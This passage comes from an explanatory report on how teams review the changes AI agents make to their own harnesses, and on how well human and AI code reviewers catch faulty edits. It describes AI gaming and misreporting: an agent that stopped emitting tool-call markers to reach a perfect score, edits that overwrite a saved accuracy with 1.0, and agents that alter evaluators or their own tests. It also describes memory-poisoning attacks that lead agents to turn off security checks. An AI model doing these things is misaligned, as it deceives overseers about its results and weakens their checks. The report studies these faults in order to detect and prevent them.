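The true share of instruction changes that get a proper review may be even lower, because Yang and colleagues excluded pull requests on which only the author had commented. But it could also be higher, since a reviewer who read the file carefully and approved the pull request without comment is counted as having made no point.

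When people did comment on the file, they most often said that something was missing, such as a rule or command the agent would need. Only 1.6% of their comments raised a security problem, but some of those were valuable. One reviewer noticed that permission to run all "cat" commands, which print files, would let the agent read the file holding the project's passwords and keys and send it to the model. This closely resembles the shop agent's request for wider folder access, where the danger also lies outside the diff.

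These pull requests are still only partly comparable to harness changes. Two thirds of them only added instructions, while the shop's agent replaced an existing one. Yang and colleagues don't report separate results for the 945 that removed or replaced existing text. Instruction files correspond to the prompts in a harness, and the study doesn't cover changes to tools, memory or control flow. Yang and colleagues mention another study of instruction files, by Arabat and Sayagh, but it counts review comments without examining their content.

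### How far this applies inside a company

A company shouldn't assume that 61%, or even 12%, of its own agents' changes go in without review. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers who get changes from strangers and have no duty to answer, whereas a company can require an approval before every merge and knows who is responsible for each agent. Knowing who is responsible matters to reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that few rule out AI-written changes as such. Respondents said their willingness to review depended on whether the change had a clear scope and reason, had been checked beyond the automatic tests, and came with a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. Reviewers under pressure may be less demanding than their survey answers suggest.

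The closest evidence on companies comes from the public repositories of AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations and counted a pull request as reviewed only if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it. For changes with no sign of AI, the review rate stayed at about 80%. It was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with traceable AI use, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few people account for much of it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls fleet operators, a name that suggests people who run many agents at once. A company whose agents continuously rewrite their own harnesses would resemble fleet operators more than the average developer.

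The exact rates won't carry over, but some of the patterns probably will. Even where approval is required, a reviewer can discuss the code and ignore the prompt file next to it, or approve a change to a test because it looks harmless. Requiring approval also doesn't help much if the only approval comes from the developer who asked for the change.

A shop can spend an afternoon going through its last 50 harness changes to check whether anyone reviewed them. For each change, it can record whether someone other than the person who started the agent approved it, and whether anyone commented on the harness file itself. If almost none of the changes have comments on that file, an approval on every pull request is poor evidence that anyone has reviewed the harness.

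## What can go wrong in a change to a harness

A bad change to an agent's own harness may make every later job worse, and the agent may also have changed the tests and logs that would have revealed the problem. If the agent instead breaks the shop's search page, the damage stays on that page, and the tests or a customer will probably reveal it.

### Effects on later work and on the checks

The effect of a harness edit depends on which part it changes. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), Gertler, Novelli and Floridi point out that an edit to retrieved information alters what the model sees, while an edit to a test alters the standard its work must meet. A new tool or a wider permission alters what the agent can do and where. They also distinguish between two controls that reviewers easily confuse. The sandbox limits what the agent's code can reach, and permissions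 determine what the agent may do inside the sandbox without asking. An agent in a perfectly sealed sandbox can still delete everything in its workspace if its permissions allow it.

A rule in the prompt is also much weaker than the same rule in code. Shah and Kathrotia tested a harness whose prompt told the agent not to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, the agent stopped without checking its work six times, compared with three times before the rule. That increase could be chance, but the rule didn't prevent the behaviour. With a check in code that blocked the exit, the agent never stopped without checking its work. So a diff that moves a check from code into the prompt weakens it, however strict the wording.

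Another problem is that agents tend to pass tests they write themselves. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models built agents and then improved them against the models' own tests. Of 132 builds, 86 reached a near-perfect score on these tests, on average by the third round. In a closer look at builds by Claude Opus 4.8, scores on the models' own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, but scores on outside tests rose by only 3.2.

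A change can make performance worse. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote programs to play games, along with tests for those programs. All 35 finished programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, yet 15 played worse than a random player. Some agents found a useful way to play but removed it in later edits, while their tests changed to fit the mistake.

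A change to a harness can pass its tests without being an improvement, even if nothing has tampered with them. The tests may be too easy, or they may rest on the same wrong assumption as the code. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 114 studies and found 24 in which gains during development carried over only partly or not at all to a separate evaluation. In one, a robot's control program kept accepting new skills that had passed every test, but the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The grader counted anything inside a sphere as a success, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the surface. A reviewer should therefore ask first for a score on tasks that played no part in writing or choosing the change.

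### Five roles and seven obligations

Harness tampering is a harness change that makes results look better or breaks a safeguard without improving the agent. The term comes from *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026), which labels each case with a functional role (the operation in which something goes wrong) and an obligation (the condition that no longer holds). A reviewer can assign both labels by comparing the harness before and after the change, without knowing what the model intended or whether its score went up.

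Suppose the shop tests each new version of its harness on 200 sample bugs before adopting it. The roles then look like this, with examples made up for the shop:

| Role | What it covers | Example of a faulty edit |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Setting up and running a version | The new version gets 300 steps per bug and the old one 100, so their scores aren't comparable |
| Evaluation | Turning results into scores or judgements | A fix counts as a pass if the shop's website starts, even when tests fail |
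| Selection | Choosing which versions to keep | The newest version always wins, even with a lower score |
| Recording | Storing versions, results and decisions | The log lists an approval that nobody gave |
| Propagation | Passing versions, notes and context to later rounds | A note tells later versions that a failed fix worked |

An edit in any of these roles can break any of the seven obligations:

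| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | The measurement supports the claim made from it | The "bug-fixing score" counts edited files |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The log contains a test run that never took place |
| Procedural integrity | An edit follows the procedure for a calculation or decision | A version skips the required second test run |
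| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions and the files they reach stay within the permitted limits | The agent reads the answers to the sample bugs |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected files keep their required contents | An edit rewrites the reference answers |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each result belongs to the right version, run and source | Last week's score appears under this week's version |
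| Required-set completeness | Every required item is present | The test drops the 20 hardest bugs and reports the pass rate for the other 180 |

The shop agent's edit to run only some of the tests falls under evaluation and required-set completeness, but only if the shop requires the full suite. If running the full suite was just a habit, the edit violates no requirement. A team therefore has to write down what its harness must always do before anyone can judge a diff this way. The categories also overlap, since skipping tests could equally count as a breach of procedure, but noticing the edit matters more than choosing the right label for it.

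### Two lines that overwrite an accuracy

Wang and colleagues open with a harness change in which most of the edits are sound, but two lines replace the overall accuracy with a fixed 1.0, or 100%, just before the harness saves it to disk. The tasks still run and the grader still marks them correctly, so the accuracy is false only in the saved record. The fault is therefore in the harness's recording role, and the obligation it violates is representational fidelity. A loop that chooses versions by their saved accuracy would treat this version as the best possible.

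A change to a harness can put a constant where a calculated value, such as the accuracy, belongs. A reviewer can find this by tracing the accuracy from the line that calculates it to the line that saves it and checking all the code that touches it in between. This is manageable for a few important numbers, even when the diff is too long to read closely.

Recalculating the accuracy from the results for individual tasks is a better check, because it doesn't depend on spotting the lines. If those results show 84 passes out of 200, the accuracy should be 42%. Any other figure in the summary needs an explanation, whether it is 100% or 47%. A jump to a perfect score is also a warning sign, especially if the previous version scored far lower.

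An edit could alter the individual results as well, so the reviewer should use an evaluator that the agent can't reach. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, combined three kinds of evidence:

- the reported score next to one from a clean, external copy of the evaluator
- a hash of the evaluator file, which is a short fingerprint that changes when anyone edits the file
- a log of the files that the program opened, including any test data it shouldn't have used

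A difference between the two scores doesn't prove tampering. When the researchers ran an agent that edited nothing, the scores still differed in 11 of the 240 runs where the evaluator was unlocked. They called such cases inconclusive unless the hash or the file log also showed a problem. A changed hash doesn't necessarily mean tampering either, because a legitimate repair to the evaluator would also change it.

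In the same experiments, agents edited the evaluator in half of their runs, although their instructions asked only for a better score. Scoring with the clean copy made those edits useless but increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. The 50% figure is a poor guide to current agents because it comes from small open models. One version of the agent may also account for all of the edits, since two versions each did half of the runs.

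### How well models find planted tampering

Real harness changes don't come with reliable labels for faulty edits, so Wang and colleagues planted faults, as researchers have done in experiments with human reviewers. They started from recorded changes made by the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows. For each change, they recovered the full diff and the earlier version of every file it touched.

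They then had the model GPT 5.6 Sol write one to five pairs of edits for each change, using real cases of tampering as examples. The two edits in a pair belonged in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. In a pair about saving results, for instance, the sound edit might round the accuracy while the faulty one replaced it. Because Sol wrote both edits, a reviewer couldn't pick out the faulty one by its writing style. People checked a sample for quality.

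The models then did two tasks. In classification (1,765 evaluation samples), the researchers pointed to particular lines and the model judged whether those lines amounted to tampering. In localization (1,801 samples), the model had to find the faulty lines itself, which is much closer to a code reviewer's job. The middle columns below cover localization, and the costs are for one complete run of it.

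| Reviewer | Classification accuracy | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
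| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | – |

Luna is nearly as accurate as Opus when it is told where to look, but when it has to search, it misses 25% of the faults, compared with 16% for Opus. The trained Qwen model seems to detect about as many faults as Opus, but only because it flags nearly everything, including 81% of the sound edits. Even the best models flag about 9% of sound edits, so most of their alarms could be false in a queue where tampering is rare.

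Searching for suspicious words would probably achieve little. The researchers also trained fastText, a simple program that classifies text by its words, and it was right 56.2% of the time, not much better than guessing.

Sol had the highest detection rate, but it also wrote the planted faults and may find its own ideas of tampering easier to recognise. The false alarm rate covers only the planted sound edits, so it doesn't measure how often the models wrongly flag the original edits around them. Wang and colleagues report no scores for human reviewers, so their results can't be used to compare people with the models on the same diffs.

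### How much tampering the published loops contain

Wang and colleagues next had Luna, chosen for its low cost, read the original changes from published runs of five systems, with nothing planted. The five are AFlow, Hyperagents, the Darwin Gödel Machine, ADAS (which searches for new agent designs) and ScientistOne (an automated research system). ScientistOne doesn't rewrite its own harness, but its agents can edit their workspace and shared settings.

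| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Sound edits per iteration needed to reach this rate by false alarms alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

The last column isn't from the study. It tests how far Luna's known errors could explain the results. An iteration is one round of changes and may contain many edits, each of which is another chance for a false alarm. If Luna wrongly flags each sound edit with probability f, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one false finding among k sound edits is

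1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f at 6.3%, ten sound edits give a 48% chance of at least one false finding. Three edits are enough to explain AFlow's rate and about five to explain ScientistOne's, so false alarms could account for most of the findings in those two systems. They explain ADAS less well, because 29 sound edits would produce 1.8 false findings per iteration on average, more than the 1.12 that Luna reported. False alarms could still explain the ADAS figure if Luna tends to stop after reporting one problem, however long the diff is.

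A standard correction for the errors of a test doesn't work here either. If d is the detection rate, the true share of tampered iterations should be

(share flagged − f) / (d − f).

With d at 74.9%, the formula gives a plausible 17.5% for AFlow but an impossible 114% for ADAS. It assumes one edit per iteration and the same error rates on real edits as on planted ones, and at least one of those assumptions must be wrong.

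Luna also misses things, so in some systems the true share could be higher than the table shows. Nobody has established which of the real changes were faulty. The researchers inspected a sample of Luna's findings by hand but left the details to a supplement. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a model judge with human review on programming tasks and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. But many harness edits are ambiguous, as the shop's testing instruction shows.

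The definition of tampering also ignores intent, so a careless bug that stores a score under the wrong version counts. The figures are a good reason for reviewers to look closely at changes from loops like these, particularly the three with the highest rates, but they don't show that 84.6% of ADAS's iterations involved cheating.

The study's breakdown by type is even less certain. It places 59% of the Hyperagents findings in evaluation and 30% of the Darwin Gödel Machine findings in recording. In the test with planted faults, Luna named the right role for only about half of the faults it found (40.2% of all cases), so the true breakdown could be quite different.

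Findings from early rounds often remained in the final agent. Wang and colleagues traced the best agent in each run back through its ancestors and counted the findings it had inherited. The final agents had 5.2 on average in Hyperagents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine, some of them from the first ten rounds of runs that lasted 80 to 100. The average was 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. (The published ADAS records don't show which version came from which.)

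Long runs have more findings partly because they have more rounds, and they have more false alarms too. At Luna's rate, an ancestry with 60 sound edits would have nearly four false findings. The study also doesn't report how long sound edits survive, and any edit normally stays until something replaces it. That persistence is still a problem for reviewers, because later diffs show only new changes. A reviewer who misses a faulty line in the second round may never see it again without opening the whole file.

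### The Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score

There is better evidence for one case of tampering in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the researchers who ran the system examined the diff and published it. The case began with an attempt to fix a different fault. When an agent's history grew very long, its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one example, it produced a log of six passing tests that it had never run. Such logs became part of the agent's own context, so it later treated the tests as passed, as Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains. (Sakana AI is one of the organisations that developed the system.)

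Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop the model from imitating tool calls and gave it a score to improve. The harness put special markers around every real tool call. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model must have been imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. An agent with no imitations earned extra points for using tools in all its calls to the model, up to a maximum of 2.0. Each version's score was its average over just three programming tasks.

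Over 150 rounds, one version legitimately reached a score of 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and tried other changes, including removing invented calls from the text. Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The check counted no imitations because it found no markers in the model's text, but the original problem remained.

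In the diff, this edit looks like ordinary tidying. The agent replaced the marked entries with a more structured, arguably neater record of each tool's name, input and result, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". The edit is harmful only because another part of the system, which the researchers had hidden from the agent, needs the markers. The researchers report that this kind of gaming happened more often when the agent could see the checking code.

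Sakana AI credits the discovery to the system's traceable record of every change, which let the researchers compare the perfect score with the edit that had produced it. A reviewer of such a diff could reach the same conclusion by asking what reads the entries that the edit removes. They would need access to the hidden checker, though, because searching only the files that the agent can see would find nothing.

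Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, but newer models still have the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports recent evidence suggesting that more capable models game their scores in more sophisticated ways.

### A reading order for a harness diff

Reviewers should start with the parts that determine whether they can trust the other evidence. A good test score means little if the same diff changed the test. Order also matters because people tend to find more faults in what they read first, as an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues suggested. The order below is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has tested it on harness changes. Reviewers who follow it can still miss faults that arise only from several edits together.

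1. **Evaluator.** This includes the tests, the grader, the list of tasks and the rule for accepting a version. Run the old evaluator on the new version and compare the scores. If the evaluator itself needs to change, review that separately. Chen and colleagues recommend recording what changed, why and who authorised it, with scores before and after on a fixed reference.

2. **Permissions.** List what the agent could read, write, run and reach before the change and what it could do afterwards, because the wording of a setting can hide a large difference. Shah and Kathrotia advise that a modified harness should never be able to give itself more access than the previous version had. Any wider access therefore needs a decision from a person outside the loop.

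3. **Logging.** For each field, marker or error message that the diff removes, find out what reads it. Recalculate a few saved results from the raw records. Check that the agent can't edit or delete the logs.

4. **Memory.** Read each new note or saved rule as an instruction for every later job, and find out which job it came from. A few maliciously designed training tasks can lead a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that turn off security checks in later, harmless tasks, according to work that Shah and Kathrotia cite. Any note that tells the agent to skip, ignore or disable something deserves a question.

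5. **Everything else.** This leaves the prompts, tools and control flow. Look for checks that have moved from code into the prompt, and for instructions from users that have disappeared. A prompt that keeps growing without better scores on unused tasks is probably collecting rules for problems that happened once or never. A sudden rise in the amount of text the agent processes per job also needs an explanation, even if the score has improved.

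## Using AI reviewers to read changes first

Few teams have time to read every harness diff in that order, so many have a model read each change first. The model can help a human reviewer, for example by explaining the diff or pointing out suspicious lines, and the reviewer may still catch faults it missed. If nobody opens the changes the model passes, it has replaced human review, and the team's detection rate is the same as the model's.

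### How an automated reviewer works

Review tools begin by collecting context, because a model that sees only a diff can't detect that a new output filter will break a check in another file. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how CodeRabbit, the most installed code review app on GitHub, copies the repository and maps how its parts depend on each other. It adds the team's settings, past bug reports, the results of more than 25 conventional code checkers, and "learnings" stored from earlier reviews. The model then reads the diff alongside this material and writes comments next to the relevant lines.

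An AI reviewer can also run code to check for suspected defects. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave a Claude model a bug report and a copy of the project with the proposed fix applied. The model could read any file, run commands, and write and run its own tests. They told it to reject a fix only for an unmet requirement or a defect that matters, and to treat remarks about style only as feedback. It ended with a list of findings and a pass or fail verdict.

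If the model can write a test that fails because of a suspected problem, a person can rerun the test instead of trusting the model's judgment. This works well for code. The only comparable test for the shop agent's edit to its testing instruction is to run the agent on sample jobs with and without the edit, which takes far longer.

What the reviewer does with its findings determines how much a mistake costs:

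| Output | What a person still reads | If the model misses a fault | If it raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | The whole change | The person may find it | Someone has to check the comment |
| Ranking | The top of the list first | The fault waits near the bottom, perhaps unread | A sound change takes up early attention |
| Pass or block | Only what the model blocks | The fault takes effect | A sound change waits until someone overrides the block |

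Many developers use AI in more than one of these ways. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who described their own use of AI in review, 79% used it to understand a change, 46% had it draft comments and chose which to post, 25% had it rank the parts of a change, and 23% let it post comments without checking them. The team behind Claude Code has Claude review and fix most changes at least once before a person looks at them, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

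### What developers do with the comments

Lin and colleagues collected comments from 239 open-source projects up to September 2025, including 332,693 written by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit. They analysed the 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that a developer had answered. Developers accepted 36.4% of these, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

In 43% of the rejections, the developer replied that the problem didn't exist, so about a quarter of all answered comments were false alarms. In one case, the tool flagged an endless loop in code that loads pages of questions, and the developer explained that the server controls when the loading stops. In another 24% of rejections, the developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose, for instance in a prototype.

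More than nine in ten comments got no reply, so these rates could be far off. The true acceptance rate may be higher, because developers who agree with a comment may just fix the code, while those who disagree have a reason to write back. But developers also ignore some comments. The share they accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month, and the models have improved a lot since the data ended.

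*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports a much higher figure from a company, where developers labelled 73.8% of the automated comments as resolved. The two studies don't necessarily disagree, because a label on a comment is a different measure from a reply to it.

About 76% of CodeRabbit's comments concerned what the code does, compared with only about a fifth of the findings Mäntylä and Lassenius sorted from human reviewers at a company. The categories differ somewhat, and a model did most of the sorting for CodeRabbit, but the gap is large enough to suggest that AI reviewers look for faults that people rarely comment on. Developers rejected CodeRabbit's comments about what the code does as invalid more often than its comments about structure and style (36% against 25%). These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the faults that CodeRabbit missed.

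### Whether people find more with help

OpenAI tested this early on with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that such critics caught more bugs than contractors paid for code review. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. Those models are long out of date, but in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, adding a person behind the classifier also caught almost nothing extra.

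In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with planted issues. They did some reviews unaided and started others from a review by ChatGPT. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised and looked mostly at the places it had flagged. With its help, they found no more high-severity issues than they did without it. They found more minor ones but saved no time and were no more confident in the result, according to a summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026).

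A current model would probably flag more of the serious issues, so reviewers who follow its comments would find more of them too. It is harder to keep those comments from steering reviewers' attention. A reviewer who looks only where the model points will miss whatever the model missed, and a better model gives people more reason to rely on it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers call this kind of miss an error of omission, and call following wrong advice an error of commission.

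*Trusting the Tool* also summarises research on reducing such errors. People rely less on a machine's recommendation when they are asked to decide before seeing it. Adding an explanation can make them rely on it more, unless the answer is easy to check. Developers may not like having to decide first, however. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred a tool that showed its review upfront to one that waited for questions. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A sensible compromise for a harness change is to read short, dangerous parts such as permissions and tests unaided, and to start with the model's comments on long stretches of unfamiliar code.

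The evidence on time is also mixed. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 200 engineers, run by the makers of a review assistant, which found that the assistant shortened reviews. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) gives the reduction as 23% per pull request and 40% per line. But reviewers would also finish sooner if they read only the lines that the assistant flagged, so a shorter review is a benefit only if they still find as many faults. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a different kind of help, AI-written patches. Reviewers who saw the patches took 5.5% longer, apparently because they felt they had to check them too. The slowdown disappeared when the patches were collapsed on the reviewer's screen.

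### Why AI users may still struggle to keep up

Most of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). Yet those who had ever used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who hadn't, with a correlation of 0.16.

A correlation like this can't show whether AI helps, because people with the most to review have the strongest reason to use it. Suppose one developer gets five reviews a week, manages easily and never tries AI. Another gets 30, starts using AI, and finds that the workload now feels like 20. AI has cut the second developer's burden by a third, but they would still show up in a survey as struggling more than the first. One interviewee had built a review agent because they realised that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

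The comparison group is also unusual, since 82% of the respondents had used AI for review and nearly all the rest had seen its comments on changes they reviewed. Only a trial that assigned AI reviewers at random could separate the effect of the tool from that of the workload. The survey is still evidence against the idea that a team can solve its capacity problem by switching on an AI reviewer and changing nothing else.

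Respondents were also quite critical of the tools. 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time, and 46% worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient. They had practical remedies for verbose or inaccurate comments, but none for overreliance. They found it most helpful when authors or AI tools checked a change before it reached a human reviewer, which removes routine mistakes without requiring the reviewer to trust the earlier check.

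Many organisations don't officially let AI replace human review. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that 57% of organisations say they require a full manual review of all AI-generated code. But in the Microsoft-led survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of developers said they more often fell short of the review they wanted to give than they did before AI-assisted coding, while 19% said they fell short less often.

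### Ten harmful edits in a thousand

Suppose an automated reviewer reads 1,000 harness edits, ten of which are harmful. It performs as Claude Opus 5 did on the planted tampering in the previous section, with a detection rate of 84.2% and a false alarm rate of 9.4%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful edits | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound edits | 93 | 897 | 990 |
| Total | 101 | 899 | 1,000 |

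Only about 8% of the flags are real, even though the reviewer is right about nine edits in ten. In general, if q is the share of edits that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

q × d / (q × d + (1 − q) × f).

Reading only the flagged edits still cuts a reviewer's work to a tenth, and one in 12 of those edits is harmful, compared with one in 100 overall. People miss more when faults are rare, so they should also do better on this queue than on the full one. But at ten minutes each, the 101 flagged edits take about 17 hours to review, and nearly all of that time goes to harmless ones. Reviewers who notice this may start dismissing flags by habit.

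The two missed edits are among 899 that look clean. A person who reads 100 of those at random has about a one-in-five chance of even opening a harmful one. Spot checks are therefore unlikely to catch the harmful edits in a single batch, but over many months they can reveal what kind of fault the model tends to miss.

The 9.4% comes from sound edits that Wang and colleagues had deliberately made to resemble tampering. A model would presumably raise fewer alarms over an ordinary rename or bug fix. The result depends heavily on this rate and on how common harmful edits are:

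| Harmful edits in 1,000 | False alarm rate | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4% | 8 | 2 | 93 | 8% |
| 10 | 3% | 8 | 2 | 30 | 22% |
| 10 | 1% | 8 | 2 | 10 | 46% |
| 100 | 9.4% | 84 | 16 | 85 | 50% |

False alarms also increase with the number of edits in each change. If the shop's 40 daily changes each contained one edit, the reviewer would flag about four a day. With five edits each, a sound change would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.906⁵), and the reviewer would flag about 16 a day.

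Asking the model to explain itself in more detail may not reduce false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more. It is safer to measure the false-alarm rate on a few hundred of the team's own past changes that turned out to be sound.

### Faults that are harder to find than tampering

The 84.2% detection rate is for planted tampering, and models do much worse on some other faults. Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 fixes agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 passed the usual benchmark tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed each fix at several effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

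| Model and effort | Wrong fixes rejected | Correct fixes rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 18 of 55 (33%) | 2 of 35 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 29 of 55 (53%) | 2 of 35 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 30 of 55 (55%) | 2 of 35 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 28 of 55 (51%) | 3 of 35 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 12 of 55 (22%) | 2 of 35 | 0.2 cents |
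| Haiku 5.5, high | 27 of 55 (49%) | 4 of 35 | 0.8 cents |

At low effort, Opus approved a fix without any visible reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews, and six of those fixes were wrong. A team that runs its reviewer on the cheapest setting may be getting such approvals. Moving Opus from low to medium effort cost only 41 cents for each extra wrong fix it caught.

The table probably makes the models look worse than they are. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the bug report may not have asked for the behaviour the stricter test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses this kind of gate, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures.

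If Opus at high effort reviewed the same 1,000 harness edits at these rates, it would catch about half of the ten harmful ones and raise 57 false alarms. About 9% of its flags would be correct, nearly the same as before, but it would miss more than twice as many harmful edits. A team can therefore learn very little about what a reviewer misses from the share of its flags that are correct.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

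Adding a second automated reviewer is cheap, and the arithmetic looks attractive. If each reviewer misses 20% of harmful edits and their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. But if both have trouble with the same edits, the second one adds much less. With a miss rate of m and a correlation of φ between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + φ × m × (1 − m).

A correlation of 1 gives 20%, as if there were only one reviewer.

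In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured such correlations among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. At that level, two reviewers who each miss 20% of problems would both miss about 10% of them. The nine judges together gave only about as much information as two independent ones, and the best single judge did roughly as well as or better than a majority vote of all nine.

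A review gate can flag an edit whenever any reviewer objects, instead of using a majority vote. It then catches at least as many bad edits as its best reviewer would alone, but it also includes every reviewer's false alarms. Two reviewers that each wrongly flag 9.4% of sound edits would together flag between 9.4% and 18.8% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

Code review probably has the same problem as Kohli's language task, but the evidence is thinner. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Both missed 65 errors, more than the 54 expected if their misses were independent.

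Together the two models found 85 errors, whereas two sessions of the author's own model found 64. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, rather than from using a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance. The 56 errors also came from the best of three runs by the same model, and the other two runs found only 37 and 29.

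*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models share a developer or are more accurate. So as models improve, a second model may catch a smaller share of the errors the first one misses, even if both miss fewer overall.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) goes further, arguing that when the author and the reviewer come from the same model family, their joint miss rate approaches that of either one alone. An experiment in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is too pessimistic. Two models each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems, then each reviewed both sets and returned a final version without being able to run the code.

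| Author | Passed without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 corrected many of its own mistakes on a second look, so a reviewer can be useful even when it is the same model as the author. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it repaired three and broke 13. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more here than its independence. The broken solutions are also a good reason to have an automated reviewer report problems in a harness change and leave the editing to someone else.

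A model can also rate its own work too highly, but this seems to depend more on whether it reviews the work in the same conversation than on which model does the review. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models rate code patches either in the conversation where the models had just written them or in a new one. In a new conversation, the ratings put a working patch above a faulty one 99% of the time. In the original conversation, this fell to 89–92%. Just telling the model that it was the author had little effect. So the shop's agent shouldn't approve its own edit at the end of a job, though a new session of the same model could reasonably review it.

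Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers also prefer familiar-looking code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solutions over DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while two other models chose Haiku's about 64% of the time. The clear preference disappeared when the researchers removed surface style, so a team could probably reduce it by running all code through the same formatter and removing comments before review.

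None of these measures gives the reviewer information that the author lacked. To provide it, *The Specification as Quality Gate* recommends an outside specification, a written statement of what the code must do. If the shop has a written rule that every fix needs a full test run, even a reviewer from the same model family can detect that the agent's edit breaks it. Without the rule, the reviewer may approve the edit for the same reason the agent made it.

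### An agent that can edit its own reviewer

In ordinary software, the review tool stays the same while the code changes. In a harness, the reviewer may be one of the parts that the agent can edit. Suppose the shop's automated reviewer has its own prompt file, and the agent proposes this change:

```
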